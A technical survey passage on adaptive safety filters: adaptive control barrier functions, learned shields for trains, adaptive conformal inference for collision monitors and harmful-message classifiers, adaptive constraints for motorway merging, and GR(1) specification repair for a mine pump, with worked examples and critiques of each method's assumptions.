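The method is conservative because the controller must keep the estimated rate of change of h at or above zero, while an ordinary barrier function allows a rate as low as −α(h). The controller therefore cannot take any action that it estimates would reduce the vehicle's margin, however large that margin is.

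Simply restoring the −α(h) term does not work. The controller cannot calculate H, because H contains the true parameter. It can calculate h, but h may be larger than H, in which case the −α(h) term would permit too fast a decrease. Taylor and Ames prove this with the system ẋ = θ + u, where x must stay between −1 and 1. Under the relaxed condition, the state and the estimate end up oscillating permanently, and x repeatedly leaves these limits.

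For cruise control, a modified barrier function makes the controller less conservative. The function is constant as long as the spare gap exceeds a chosen width and falls to zero only within that width, so the condition restricts the car only when it is close to the limit. The estimate also stops changing where the function is constant. With h = x in the one-dimensional example, the update rule would be θ̂̇ = −γ, so the estimate would fall forever, whatever θ was, and the vehicle would move further and further from the boundary. This parameter drift in the cautious direction is safe but makes the vehicle useless.

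In Taylor and Ames's simulation, the controller started with resistance estimates ten times too high. The barrier function failed to keep the required gap without adaptation, but with adaptation the car kept it throughout. Taylor and Ames used one estimate for safety and a separate one for reaching the desired speed, because the two update rules can conflict. Engineers therefore should not assume that the safety estimate is close to the true resistance.

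The proof still assumes that the parameters are constant and that engineers know a limit on the initial error. In the simulation, the car ahead drove at a constant speed. The controller could also exceed its acceleration and braking limits at a penalty, so that it could always satisfy the safety condition, but a real car cannot brake harder than its tyres allow.

### Adjusting the adaptation gain

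Lopez and Slotine removed part of the conservatism with a robust adaptive barrier function, which they summarise in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022). The function lets a vehicle reduce its margin to a buffer of E²/(2γ), where E is the largest possible estimation error. With γ = 20, the buffer is 0.1 when E = 2 and about 0.006 if measurements reduce E to 0.5. The smaller buffer is safe only if the parameter stays within the narrower range, as with the bound L.

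The 2022 paper deals with safe sets that depend on the unknown parameter. For example, a train needs more distance to stop on a steeper downhill slope. When the controller revises its estimate of the slope, the safe set changes, and a train that was inside it may suddenly be outside solely because of the revision.

Lopez and Slotine compensate by multiplying the adaptation gain by a factor s, which can vary during operation between 1 and a fixed maximum. Their proof uses the product s·(h + η), where η is a small positive constant. If a new estimate lowers h + η by 20%, s rises by 25% and the product stays the same. The larger s also speeds up adaptation when a change in the estimate threatens safety. When a change increases the margin, s can fall or stay the same.

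The compensation has a limit because s has a maximum. In one formula that Lopez and Slotine suggest, s = 1 + arctan(ρ) with ρ between 0 and 10, s can rise from 1 to about 2.5, enough to make up for a fall of about 60% in h + η. They suggest resetting ρ when it grows too large, but say that this needs further analysis to make sure the system remains safe. They can also damp its growth, but this weakens the guarantee.

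The method requires the unknown parameter to be constant and within a known range, and a safe control to exist for every value in that range. It also requires exact knowledge of how the controls affect the vehicle. This last requirement excludes the icy road from the stopping-distance example, because the unknown friction determines how strongly the brakes can slow the car.

### The composite method and its cruise-control test

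Kamaldar derives the update rule from a single quantity with three parts. The first grows without limit as the vehicle approaches the safety boundary, the second depends on the vehicle's distance from its goal, and the third depends on the estimation error. Near the boundary, the first part dominates and quickly moves the estimate towards values that require more caution. The rule also uses the difference between predicted and measured motion, so the estimate can improve when the vehicle's movements are informative enough. Projection keeps the estimate within a fixed range.

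In the cruise-control simulation, the driver wanted 26 m/s, and the car ahead changed speed in steps between 10 and 18 m/s over 100 seconds. Both filters kept the car outside the 1.8-second limit and needed about the same braking effort.

| | Composite adaptive filter | Robust filter |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest spare gap | 0.17 m | 2.81 m |
| Average spare gap | 0.53 m | 6.27 m |

The estimates did not converge to the true resistance because the car drove at nearly constant speed most of the time, which yielded little information. The car still stayed safe, as expected from the proof.

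The comparison makes adaptation look more valuable than it is, because the robust filter is designed for a very unlikely danger. Its range for the three resistance coefficients includes negative values, which would push the car forwards. At 18 m/s, the filter allows for a push of about 6,500 N, enough to accelerate the car at 0.4 g. A robust filter based only on the assumption that resistance is never negative would need far less room. The barrier condition gives these spare gaps once the car has settled behind the car ahead.

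| Speed of the car ahead | Robust filter as simulated | Robust filter with resistance of at least zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.8 m | 0.6 m |
| 14 m/s | 5.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 6.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 18 m/s | 9.0 m | 1.9 m |

The last column averages about 1.3 m, compared with 0.53 m for the adaptive filter. Adaptation would then save about 0.7 m of road instead of 5.7 m. A better fixed assumption would therefore provide most of the benefit in this test, though engineers would have to add an allowance for downhill slopes, which push a car forwards.

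Kamaldar also proves that the adaptive condition permits every control that the robust one does. This holds for any estimate inside the range, even a very bad one, so the proof shows that the method is more permissive, not that it has learned anything. The extra freedom can still matter. In another simulation, the robust filter failed entirely when a drone had to fly through a 0.4 m gap in an unknown crosswind.

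In a third simulation, a robot steered around a circular obstacle while an unknown drift pushed it. It reached its target in 7.42 seconds with the adaptive filter and 8.40 seconds with the robust one. The barrier function is a difference of squared distances, so the adaptive filter's reported minimum of 0.04 corresponds to a clearance of about 4 mm, compared with about 5 cm for the robust filter. The proof holds for any bounded error in the measured rate of change of the state, but it assumes that the robot's position is known exactly, and with 4 mm of clearance, a position error of 5 mm could cause a collision.

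The proof also applies only if the parameters are constant and the range contains their true values. The proof puts no limit on the control force, although the simulated car could not brake harder than 0.25 g. For parameters that change slowly, Kamaldar suggests adding leakage in future work.

### A buffer that follows the tracking error

Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, set the margin according to the tracking error, which is the difference between the real vehicle and a reference model. The reference model is a simulated vehicle that responds exactly as the designers want, and the controller makes the real vehicle follow it. A safety condition keeps the reference model far enough from the boundary that the real vehicle cannot cross it despite the tracking error. As the error shrinks, so does the margin,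 down to a small value that the designers choose.

The tracking error can vanish even if the parameter estimates remain wrong, so the vehicle can use the space near the boundary without first making special manoeuvres to identify its parameters.

The safe set needs room for the buffer at the start, when the error may be large. If the safe set has a passage narrower than the largest possible initial error, the controller may be unable to keep both the real vehicle and the reference model safe. In the simulation, this error was at most 1.41, within the 2.00 that the safe set allowed. Where a passage is too narrow, designers have to exclude it, relax the limits or find tighter bounds on the parameters.

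In the simulation, a mass on a spring had a target inside a circular pillar, so it had to stop at the pillar's edge. The controller's initial estimate of the spring stiffness was 0.5 N/m, less than half the true 1.2 N/m, so the spring pulled the mass towards the pillar more strongly than expected. The earlier barrier functions of Taylor and Ames and of Lopez and Slotine also prevented a collision, but they kept the mass at a distance that depended on how wide a range of parameters the designers had allowed for. With the new buffer, the mass could move closer as the tracking error shrank.

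Fisher and colleagues designed a second version for cases where the mass is unknown. Near the boundary, it applies the worst-case control; further away, it applies a control that assumes successful adaptation; in between, it blends the two. This version doesn't need a wide safe set, but with 100 updates per second, the control force sometimes switched rapidly back and forth. The switching disappeared when the controller also used measurements to rule out impossible parameter values.

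This buffer can widen again without a separate rule, unlike the learned bound in the one-dimensional example. If a parameter changes and the vehicle starts to deviate from the reference model, the buffer grows with the tracking error. But the proof assumes constant parameters, so it does not guarantee that the buffer would grow fast enough. It also assumes that sensors measure the full state and that the actuators can deliver any force the controller commands. Fisher and colleagues leave limits on the force to future work.

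### Keeping a backup manoeuvre available

*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses limits on force. A vehicle with weak brakes has to act early, so a backup barrier function looks ahead. It predicts the path the vehicle would take if it switched now to a simple backup controller, and it accepts the current state only if that path stays safe and ends in a region where the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely.

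Daş and colleagues run the prediction with estimated parameters. Errors in these estimates make the prediction wrong, so the method tightens the safety limits by the largest possible prediction error, calculated from certified bounds on each estimate. This largest possible error can grow exponentially with the length of the prediction, so long predictions or poor initial bounds may leave no acceptable states. If the filter finds no permitted control, the vehicle switches to the backup controller.

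In one simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) was about 59% heavier than its nominal model, and five other parameters were also uncertain. It had to approach a wall to place a payload while keeping a minimum distance and height. A backup barrier function that used the nominal model intervened too late, and the drone sank below the minimum height. With the adaptive version, the drone stayed within all the limits.

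The method assumes that every parameter is fixed and lies in a known range, and that the backup controller works for the whole range. The first assumption matters most for the certified bounds. In the estimator that Daş and colleagues use as their example, each bound is the initial bound multiplied by a factor that can only fall. That factor depends on how informative the data have been, not on whether the latest data fit the estimate. If the drone dropped its payload in flight, the bounds would keep shrinking around an estimate that might now be wrong.

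The backup controller has to work for the whole original range, not just the narrowed one, so a drone already in the backup region should stay safe after any change within that range. A drone on its way there still depends on the prediction for its safety.

### Proofs that leave the bounds open

With the method in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), engineers prove beforehand that a shield is safe for any correct bounds on the unknown quantities. During operation, the system learns the bounds from its measurements, and the shield permits more actions as the bounds tighten.

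The main example is a train that must stop before a point that the railway's scheduler assigns. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for one control cycle. A learned controller drives the train, and the shield enforces these two rules.

In one version, when the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If B is the strongest braking command, the guaranteed braking rate that the shield can use is the lowest possible θ times B, minus the highest possible φ. Suppose B is 1 m/s², and θ is known only to be at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1 m/s². The guaranteed rate is then 0.6 m/s², so the train can stop from 20 m/s within 333 m. If measurements tighten the bounds to at least 0.9 for θ and at most 0.02 m/s² for φ, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.88 m/s² and the stopping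 distance falls to 227 m.

The engineers have to prove several statements before the train runs:

- The safety condition holds at the start, still holds after every control cycle, and implies that the train has not passed its stopping point.
- Tighter bounds can only make the condition easier to satisfy, so new knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.
- Every rule for calculating a bound from measurements is correct, given the stated assumptions about the train, the track and the measurement noise.

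Engineers can do this work with a proof assistant, software that checks each logical step. During operation, the train only has to insert numbers into the already proved formulas, which takes far less computing than constructing a new proof.

Feng and colleagues also consider a track whose slope varies in an unknown way. They assume a limit F on how much the slope can add to the train's acceleration and a limit k on how much this effect can change per metre. A measurement gives a tight bound at the point where it is taken, and the bound loosens by k for every metre the train moves, up to F. With F = 0.3 m/s² and k = 0.001 m/s² per metre, a measured bound of 0.05 m/s² rises to 0.15 m/s² after 100 m and returns to 0.3 m/s² after 250 m. The bound in the one-dimensional example needed to widen in the same way, but with time instead of distance.

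### The probability budget and a changing parameter

Measurements are noisy, so a bound calculated from them may be wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore give a probabilistic guarantee. The system has a safety budget, which is the total probability of error it allows, and divides it among the bounds. The probability that at least one bound is wrong is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities, so a budget of 1% allows 100 bounds that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, or a single bound with a 1 in 100 chance.

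Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². To be wrong only once in 10,000 times, an upper bound based on one measurement needs a margin of 0.37 m/s². If the train averages 100 independent measurements of the same quantity, the margin falls to 0.037 m/s². Accepting a 1 in 100 chance of error would reduce it to 0.023 m/s² but use up the whole budget. The train can therefore get a tighter bound by waiting for more data or by using more of its budget.

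The best choice depends on the journey, since a tight bound helps little when the stopping point is far away. Feng and colleagues let a learned policy decide when to calculate a bound and how to allocate the budget. The policy can waste the budget and leave the train with an overly cautious shield, but it cannot make the bounds less reliable than the proof guarantees. They illustrate the framework with four case studies.

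This protection depends on the parameters staying constant. In the version with unknown θ and φ, the system replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter. Suppose the train has learned that θ is at least 0.9, and wet rails then reduce θ to 0.7 while φ stays at 0.02 m/s². The train now brakes at 0.68 m/s² and needs 294 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the shield still lets it wait to brake until 227 m remain. It passes its stopping point at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). With the original bounds, the train would have started to brake at 333 m and stopped in time.

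The probability budget limits the chance that noise produces a wrong bound, assuming all the measurements describe the same θ, so it does not cover this error. More measurements from dry rails would tighten the bound and make the shield more permissive, but they would provide no information about wet rails.

A train also has less time to correct its bound than the vehicle in the one-dimensional example. That vehicle stays safe if it restores the original bound any time before it reaches the boundary. A train at 20 m/s on wet rails has to restore its bound while at least 294 m remain, because even full braking cannot stop it in a shorter distance.

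If engineers know how quickly braking can deteriorate, they could let the bound on θ loosen with time, as the slope bound loosens with distance. This might work for brakes that gradually heat up or wear down. But a patch of wet leaves can reduce grip within a few metres, so to guard against that, the shield would have to keep the original bound on θ however good the recent measurements were.

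## Safety thresholds retuned from recent errors and forecasts

The train's shield uses a stopping-distance formula with only a few unknown numbers, but many learned systems have no such formula. Instead, a neural network predicts how close the system will come to danger, and the system intervenes if the predicted margin is below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how wrong the predictions tend to be, which varies with conditions.

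A system can retune its safety threshold using its recent errors or a forecast of how conditions will change. Using recent errors doesn't require knowing what has changed, but the system becomes more cautious only after it has made errors. With a correct forecast, the system can tighten the threshold before those errors occur.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will be one second from now and has recorded the errors of 99 such predictions. It takes the 95th smallest error, say 0.6 m, as its margin. The next error will then be at most 0.6 m with a probability of at least 95%, regardless of how accurate the predictor is.

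This holds if the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If it starts to rain and people run, the errors recorded in dry weather no longer represent the new ones. Errors from successive moments of one journey also break it, because a large error now makes another one likely a moment later.

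Robust conformal prediction adds an extra margin for shifts up to a stated size. Lin and colleagues included it in tests of their safety monitor. Every shift they tested exceeded that size, and the margins covered fewer errors than intended.

### Adaptive conformal inference

In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which makes no assumption about the data. It adjusts the margin after every prediction:

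α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, and err(t) is 1 if the error at step t exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. The system sets its margin to cover a share 1 − α(t) of past errors, so a smaller α(t) means a wider margin. The constant γ sets how fast α(t) changes. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each step whose error exceeds the margin lowers α(t) by 0.0095, and every other step raises it by 0.0005. If α(t) falls to zero or below, the margin becomes infinite and the system has to assume the worst case.

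Whatever the data, the average error rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

where α₁ is the starting value of α(t). With α = α₁ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.096. Read as a limit in both directions, it would permit an average error rate of 14.6%, nearly three times the target.

The actual limit on errors is much tighter. Adding up all the updates gives

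average error rate − α = (α₁ − α(T+1))/(γT)

An infinite margin produces no errors, so α(t) cannot fall below −γ. The average error rate can therefore exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is 0.006 in the example, for a maximum of 5.6%. The larger figure of 0.096 applies only when the error rate is below the target.

### What happens after a calm period

A limit on the average error rate does not prevent a long run of errors. At a 5% target, 19 error-free steps undo the tightening from one error. After 1,000 error-free steps, the α(t) of the system in the example has risen from 0.05 to 0.55, and the margin covers only 45% of the past errors. If conditions then suddenly deteriorate and keep getting worse, the system can make 58 errors in a row before its margin becomes infinite. The average over all 1,058 steps is 5.5%, so the guarantee still holds.

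This is a form of parameter drift, since α(t) moves steadily in one direction as long as no error occurs. The drift follows from the method's goal of making errors at the target rate. An error rate below the target counts as unnecessary caution, but on an empty road it may only mean that nothing has tested the predictions.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) object to adaptive conformal methods because the methods' guarantees apply to an average over time and do not ensure safety at each moment.

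Capping α(t) would reduce the problem. With a cap of 0.10, the system can make at most 11 errors in a row, however long the calm period was. The cap can only widen the margin, so the average still cannot exceed 5.6%. In easy conditions, though, the system would be more cautious than its target requires.

### The ACoFi safety filter

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the update rule to vehicles that navigate by camera images, in a method called Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi). A neural network scores the safety of each action the driving controller proposes, giving low scores to actions that would lead towards an obstacle. A conventional filter hands control to a learned backup policy when the score falls below a fixed threshold.

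ACoFi adds an allowance for overestimated scores. After each step, it computes from the new image what the previous score should have been and records any overestimate. It sets the allowance to cover a share 1 − α(t) of these overestimates. The driving controller keeps control only if its score exceeds roughly the fixed threshold plus the allowance.

The allowance cannot be negative, which usefully keeps ACoFi from becoming much more permissive than the fixed filter, even after a long calm period. However, the extra caution may return slowly. At the 20% target used in the first test, four error-free steps cancel one error, and α(t) can keep rising after the allowance has reached zero. Huriot and colleagues suggest carrying the adaptation over from one task to the next, but a series of easy tasks could then delay the response to a hard one.

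In the first test, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. The network had learned from a car with constant speed and exact steering, and the tests added random disturbances to the speed, the steering, or both. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

| Disturbance | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Steps under backup policy, fixed threshold | Steps under backup policy, ACoFi |
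|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Without a filter, the car had 15 to 20 unsafe steps per run. With either filter, it always reached its goals, so using the backup policy more often did little harm to its performance.

A second simulation was harder, with movable obstacles and more complex dynamics. In 1,000 steps, the fixed filter allowed 140.1 unsafe steps on average, while ACoFi allowed 36.0 with a 20% target and 19.9 with a 10% target. The car reached 1.16 goals with the fixed filter, 1.20 with ACoFi at the 20% target, and 0.80 at the 10% target. With no filter, it reached 5.92 goals but had 287.2 unsafe steps. Both kinds of filter therefore greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, but at the 20% target it reached about as many with the adaptive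 threshold as with the fixed one.

Huriot and colleagues chose the fixed threshold that best balanced safety and performance, so the comparison is reasonable. But a step counts as "unsafe" in these results when the network's own score is too low, whether or not there is a collision. ACoFi also uses values from the same network to check earlier scores. If the network overlooks an obstacle in two successive images, the scores agree and ACoFi records no error. The method therefore depends on the assumption that errors in the learned score reflect changes in real safety.

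Huriot and colleagues describe the guarantee as "soft". A 20% target allows the filter's lower limit on the next score to be wrong in one step out of five over the long run, or about 120 of the 600 steps in the first test. The results were far better than that, but the theory does not explain why. ACoFi also does not certify that the backup policy is safe.

### A collision monitor that learns of its errors late

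Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts five steps ahead and adjusts its alarm threshold by the same rule. It can check each prediction only after those five steps have passed, so its threshold always lags slightly behind current conditions.

Its guarantee is weak for short runs. Lin and colleagues used a 10% target and γ = 0.005. With these settings, the average error rate can still reach 20.5% over 200 steps, the longest run in their first test.

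That test used a simulated small racing car in a corridor with four right-angle turns. The car steered using 21 lidar rays, and the researchers removed some of them or added noise. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Recall, five rays missing | Precision, five rays missing | Recall, strong noise | Precision, strong noise |
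|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 48% | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Conformal prediction | 56% | 85% | 90% | 79% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 56% | 92% | 96% | 61% |
| Adaptive conformal inference with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 79% |

With strong noise, adapting the threshold caught more violations than a fixed conformal margin but caused more false alarms. With five rays missing, it caught no more violations than the fixed margin. Average errors were a poor guide to performance at critical moments. The rate at which the car met its safety requirement stayed within the theoretical bounds but fell suddenly in difficult places such as sharp corners.

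Retraining made the larger difference with missing rays. The monitor saves the movements it predicted badly, and the researchers train an additional predictor on them. During operation, the monitor selects whichever predictor best fits the current movement. This helps when a disturbance recurs, but the first time a sensor fails, the monitor has only the old predictor and a threshold that hasn't adjusted yet.

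### Classifiers that do not learn whether they were wrong

The update rule cannot run without err(t), which a car can measure within seconds of making a prediction. A classifier that screens messages to a language model for harmful requests usually cannot measure it, because nobody labels the messages in real time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) leaves adaptive conformal inference to future work and tests a substitute that needs no labels.

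A monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen set of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a limit. Because the reference set never changes, a shift in scores cannot be gradually absorbed into the baseline. This matters because anyone who controls part of the material a threshold screens may be able to move the threshold deliberately if it is tuned on that material.

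Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift, in 800 runs. The monitor raised an alarm in every run. In 86.8% of runs, it did so only after the shift and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 messages. Averages for individual combinations of classifier and shift ranged from 24 to 94 messages, and no classifier had the shortest delay for every kind of shift, so a limit tuned on one classifier may not suit another.

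These shifts were easy to notice because the streams switched from harmless messages to mostly harmful ones. The results show that the monitor detects a large change in scores, but not that it detects a drop in the classifier's accuracy. The monitor also raised false alarms in 2.0% to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent with more varied harmless traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on that traffic.

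After an alarm, the system tries to repair its conformal margin by weighting each old example by how closely it resembles the new traffic and recomputing the margin. The classifier abstains if the margin leaves both labels possible, or neither. The margin is meant to keep the true label among the possible ones 90% of the time.

When the traffic changed to paraphrased harmful requests, this coverage fell to between 17.5% and 39.5%. Reweighting raised it from 39.5% to 78.5% for one classifier but raised it by no more than 1.5 percentage points for the other three.

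The weights come from a simple model that learns to distinguish old messages from new ones. The classifiers represent each message by 768 to 4,096 numbers, and there were only 300 old examples, so the model could separate the two groups perfectly. It therefore gave every old example the minimum weight, and equal weights barely change the margin. The system reported no error, so an operator would have assumed that the adaptation was working. A check for equal weights would reveal this failure and could trigger a fallback.

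Compressing each message's representation to 32 numbers made the reweighting work for two of the classifiers. On a collection of real jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for one and from 69.0% to 89.5% for the other. The reweighting failed again with 128 numbers. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained, so the higher coverage may come partly from the classifiers leaving more messages undecided.

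### Shift caused by the system's own behaviour

A new threshold can change the conditions it was meant for. Suppose a robot keeps no extra distance from other robots while it records how accurately it predicts their movements. It then computes a safety margin from these records and applies it. The other robots respond to its wider detours by moving differently, so the records no longer reflect how accurate its predictions are. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this endogenous distribution shift.

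Their remedy is to repeat the calibration. The robot operates with the new margin, collects fresh data and recomputes the margin, repeating these steps until the margin stops changing. The margin settles if each change in it causes a smaller change in the next one. For example, if every new margin is 1 m plus half the previous one, the sequence starting from zero is 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 m, and it approaches 2 m. With a multiplier of 1.2 instead of one half, the sequence is 0, 1, 2.2 and 3.64 m, and it grows without limit.

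The proof assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the margin. But near a narrow gap, a slightly larger margin can make a robot wait instead of driving through, which abruptly changes how the other robots behave. During each round of calibration, the robots also rely on a margin that may still be wrong. In simulations with two and three robots, the method's success rates were up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods.

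The same problem can affect safety filters. In ACoFi's second test, the network had learned from trips by the unfiltered controller. The filter then steered the car into situations that were rare on those trips, where the network's scores were less reliable.

### Thresholds that follow an observed condition

Rahaman and colleagues link the margin to something the system can observe, such as traffic density, so that it can adjust without waiting for errors. Before deployment, they train a generative model to simulate how other road users move at different densities. During operation, the system measures the density, generates synthetic examples for it and computes a conformal margin from them. It then adds a second margin to account for differences between simulated and real traffic.

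The resulting guarantee covers a whole trip. With a 5% target, at most one trip in 20 should contain a prediction error larger than the margin. Adaptive conformal inference allows such errors in 5% of all steps, which could mean several on every trip. The stronger guarantee requires engineers to state in advance how far the generative model can be from reality. In simulations, the whole-trip method led to fewer safety violations than a planner calibrated only on the original training conditions.

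### LILAC+ and the speed of adaptation

LILAC+, which Tomashevskiy (2026) presents in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, also forecasts how the conditions will change. The test case is a simulated car merging onto a motorway. The "context" consists of the traffic density, how aggressively other drivers behave and how noisy the sensors are. LILAC+ predicts the next contexts from how often each one has followed another, with a preference for no change. It then applies three types of constraint:

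- Context-based constraints set the required gaps, time to collision and closing speed for the current and predicted context.
- Adaptation-speed constraints tighten these limits if the context may change faster than the system can adapt.
- Soft-to-hard constraints divide the remaining safety budget, a limit on the total safety cost of a trip, into a limit for each step.

The second type addresses a problem that the other methods in this section leave open. A system may know how to adapt and still be too slow, like the vehicle near its boundary that had 0.14 seconds to restore its original bound. LILAC+ computes the ratio

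ρ = required adaptation speed / achievable adaptation speed

The required speed is the size of the predicted change in context divided by the time until it occurs. If the context will change by 0.6 units over 10 steps, the required speed is 0.06 per step. If the system can manage only 0.04 per step, the ratio of required to achievable speed, ρ, is 1.5, and the limits tighten before the change occurs.

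The ratio ρ also affects the safety budget. Suppose a budget of 10 remains for 100 steps, which allows a cost of 0.1 per step. LILAC+ divides this by 1 + a·R + b·max(0, ρ − 1), where R is the predicted risk and a and b are constants. With R = a = b = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the allowance falls to 0.04.

The achievable speed is hard to estimate. LILAC+ derives it from the largest recent change after which the car returned to permitted actions without using its fallback. One lucky recovery can therefore make the system look more adaptable than it is and keep the limits loose. Without a recent recovery, LILAC+ uses a cautious default.

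Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with fixed limits and with no safety limits, in a car facing strong changes in context. The table shows averages over 30 runs. A violation is a time step in which the car broke a safety requirement.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive limits (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits alone prevented about 97% of the violations, even though the conditions kept changing. Adaptation prevented two-thirds of the rest. In the insulin pump and the train, adaptation relaxed the limits and improved performance, but here it reduced the reward by 8% compared with fixed limits. Fixed limits reduced the reward by about 0.36 units for each violation they prevented, and adaptation reduced it by about 3 units for each additional violation it prevented. That may be worthwhile if the violations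 are near-collisions at high speed, but the count does not distinguish them from minor ones.

Stricter fixed limits might also have prevented some of the remaining violations, but the main comparison does not include any. One result suggests that LILAC+ did more than tighten every limit. Its measured clearance from other cars was about 5% lower than with fixed limits, yet it had fewer violations, so it may have kept its distance at more useful moments.

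The detector also read the current context directly from the simulator, which no real car can do. The experiment therefore shows what adaptive limits can achieve when the traffic conditions and sensor noise are already known. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that wrong or unforeseen contexts can lead to the wrong constraints. The method also fails if no permitted action is left and no workable fallback exists.

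### Inferring the context from experience

Tomashevskiy's *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the detector's advantage. One neural network infers the context from recent movements and their results, and a second network forecasts the context 10 updates ahead. The achievable adaptation is now a fixed threshold, calibrated on changes from which the system recovered during training, so it is less sensitive to one lucky recovery. But the calibration leaves out failed recoveries, so the threshold may allow changes that the system survived only some of the time.

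In the same merging task, the full method combined a penalty during learning with a shield that replaced risky actions. It reduced the violation rate from 6.9% to 4.4% in the first 1,000 steps after a change. The shield alone had a rate of 5.1% in this period. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, its rate was 3.1%, compared with 4.0% for the full method and 7.0% for the system without either component.

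These figures are weak evidence of how quickly the system recovers from a change, because the context had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step period contained about 500 further changes. The comparison also lacks a system with fixed limits, although fixed limits had prevented nearly all the violations in the LILAC+ test, and it does not fully report how well the cars performed their task.

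A third method, in Tomashevskiy's *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), allows for forecast errors. It assumes that the context stays constant during each trip and changes between trips in a predictable pattern. Conformal prediction puts a region of plausible contexts around each forecast, and the car may take only actions that are safe for every context in the region. If it finds no such action, it uses a cautious fallback. In simulations, the method substantially reduced collisions, and it generally remained effective on motorway, junction and racetrack layouts it had not trained on.

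Forecasting does not remove the problem of calm periods, because the size of the region depends on forecast errors from a sliding window of recent trips. After a series of predictable trips, the region shrinks, and an unexpected change is more likely to fall outside it.

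## A mine pump controller that rewrites its rules after an assumption fails

The adaptive methods described so far change a number, such as a friction estimate or an alarm threshold, but not the rules that use it. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) developed a shield that can rewrite the rules during operation.

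Their main example is a mine pump, a standard test problem for programs that construct controllers automatically. Sensors report whether the water in the mine is high and whether methane is present, and the controller decides at every time step whether the pump runs. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

- **High-water rule:** if the water is high, the pump must be on at the next step.
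- **Methane rule:** if methane is present, the pump must be off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- **Pumping assumption:** after two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- **Separation assumption:** high water and methane never occur together.

If high water and methane do occur together, the rules require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, so every possible action breaks one of them.

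### How a program computes the shield

As with other shields, a synthesis program removes every state from which the environment could force a violation. It starts with the states in which every action breaks a rule and works backwards until it finds no more states to remove. The shield allows any action that keeps the system within the remaining states.

| Sensor readings | Pump at the next step |
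|---|---|
| Neither high water nor methane | On or off |
| High water only | On |
| Methane only | Off |
| Both | No permitted action |

Under the separation assumption, the environment never produces the state in the last row, so the other three states are safe. In the first, the learned controller may choose its own action, such as pumping while electricity is cheap.

Without the assumption, the environment could produce high water and methane together after any state. The program would then remove every state, leaving no shield. Engineers therefore cannot fix the specification just by deleting the false assumption.

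The specification is written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. Synthesis from GR(1) takes polynomial time, whereas synthesis from full temporal logic can take doubly exponential time, so recomputing a shield during operation is more realistic with GR(1). GR(1) specifications can also include goals that the system must reach repeatedly. The shield keeps these goals achievable but does not force the learned controller to reach them.

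### The repair procedure

When an assumption fails, the system goes through five steps:

1. A runtime monitor compares each new observation with the assumptions. If one is false, the system pauses normal operation.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit what the monitor observed. For the mine pump, it can simply remove the separation assumption.
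3. The synthesis program tests whether the system can still meet all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If it can, the guarantees stay as they are.
4. If it cannot, the synthesis program produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program weakens the guarantees so that this behaviour no longer counts as a violation. This step may need several rounds.
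5. The synthesis program computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

For the mine pump, the counter-strategy is to produce high water and methane together. Weakening either rule would remove the conflict. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the high-water rule because they considered pumping in methane highly dangerous. The new rule only requires the pump to be on when the water is high and there is no methane.

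They prove four properties of every repair:

- The observed events are consistent with the new assumptions.
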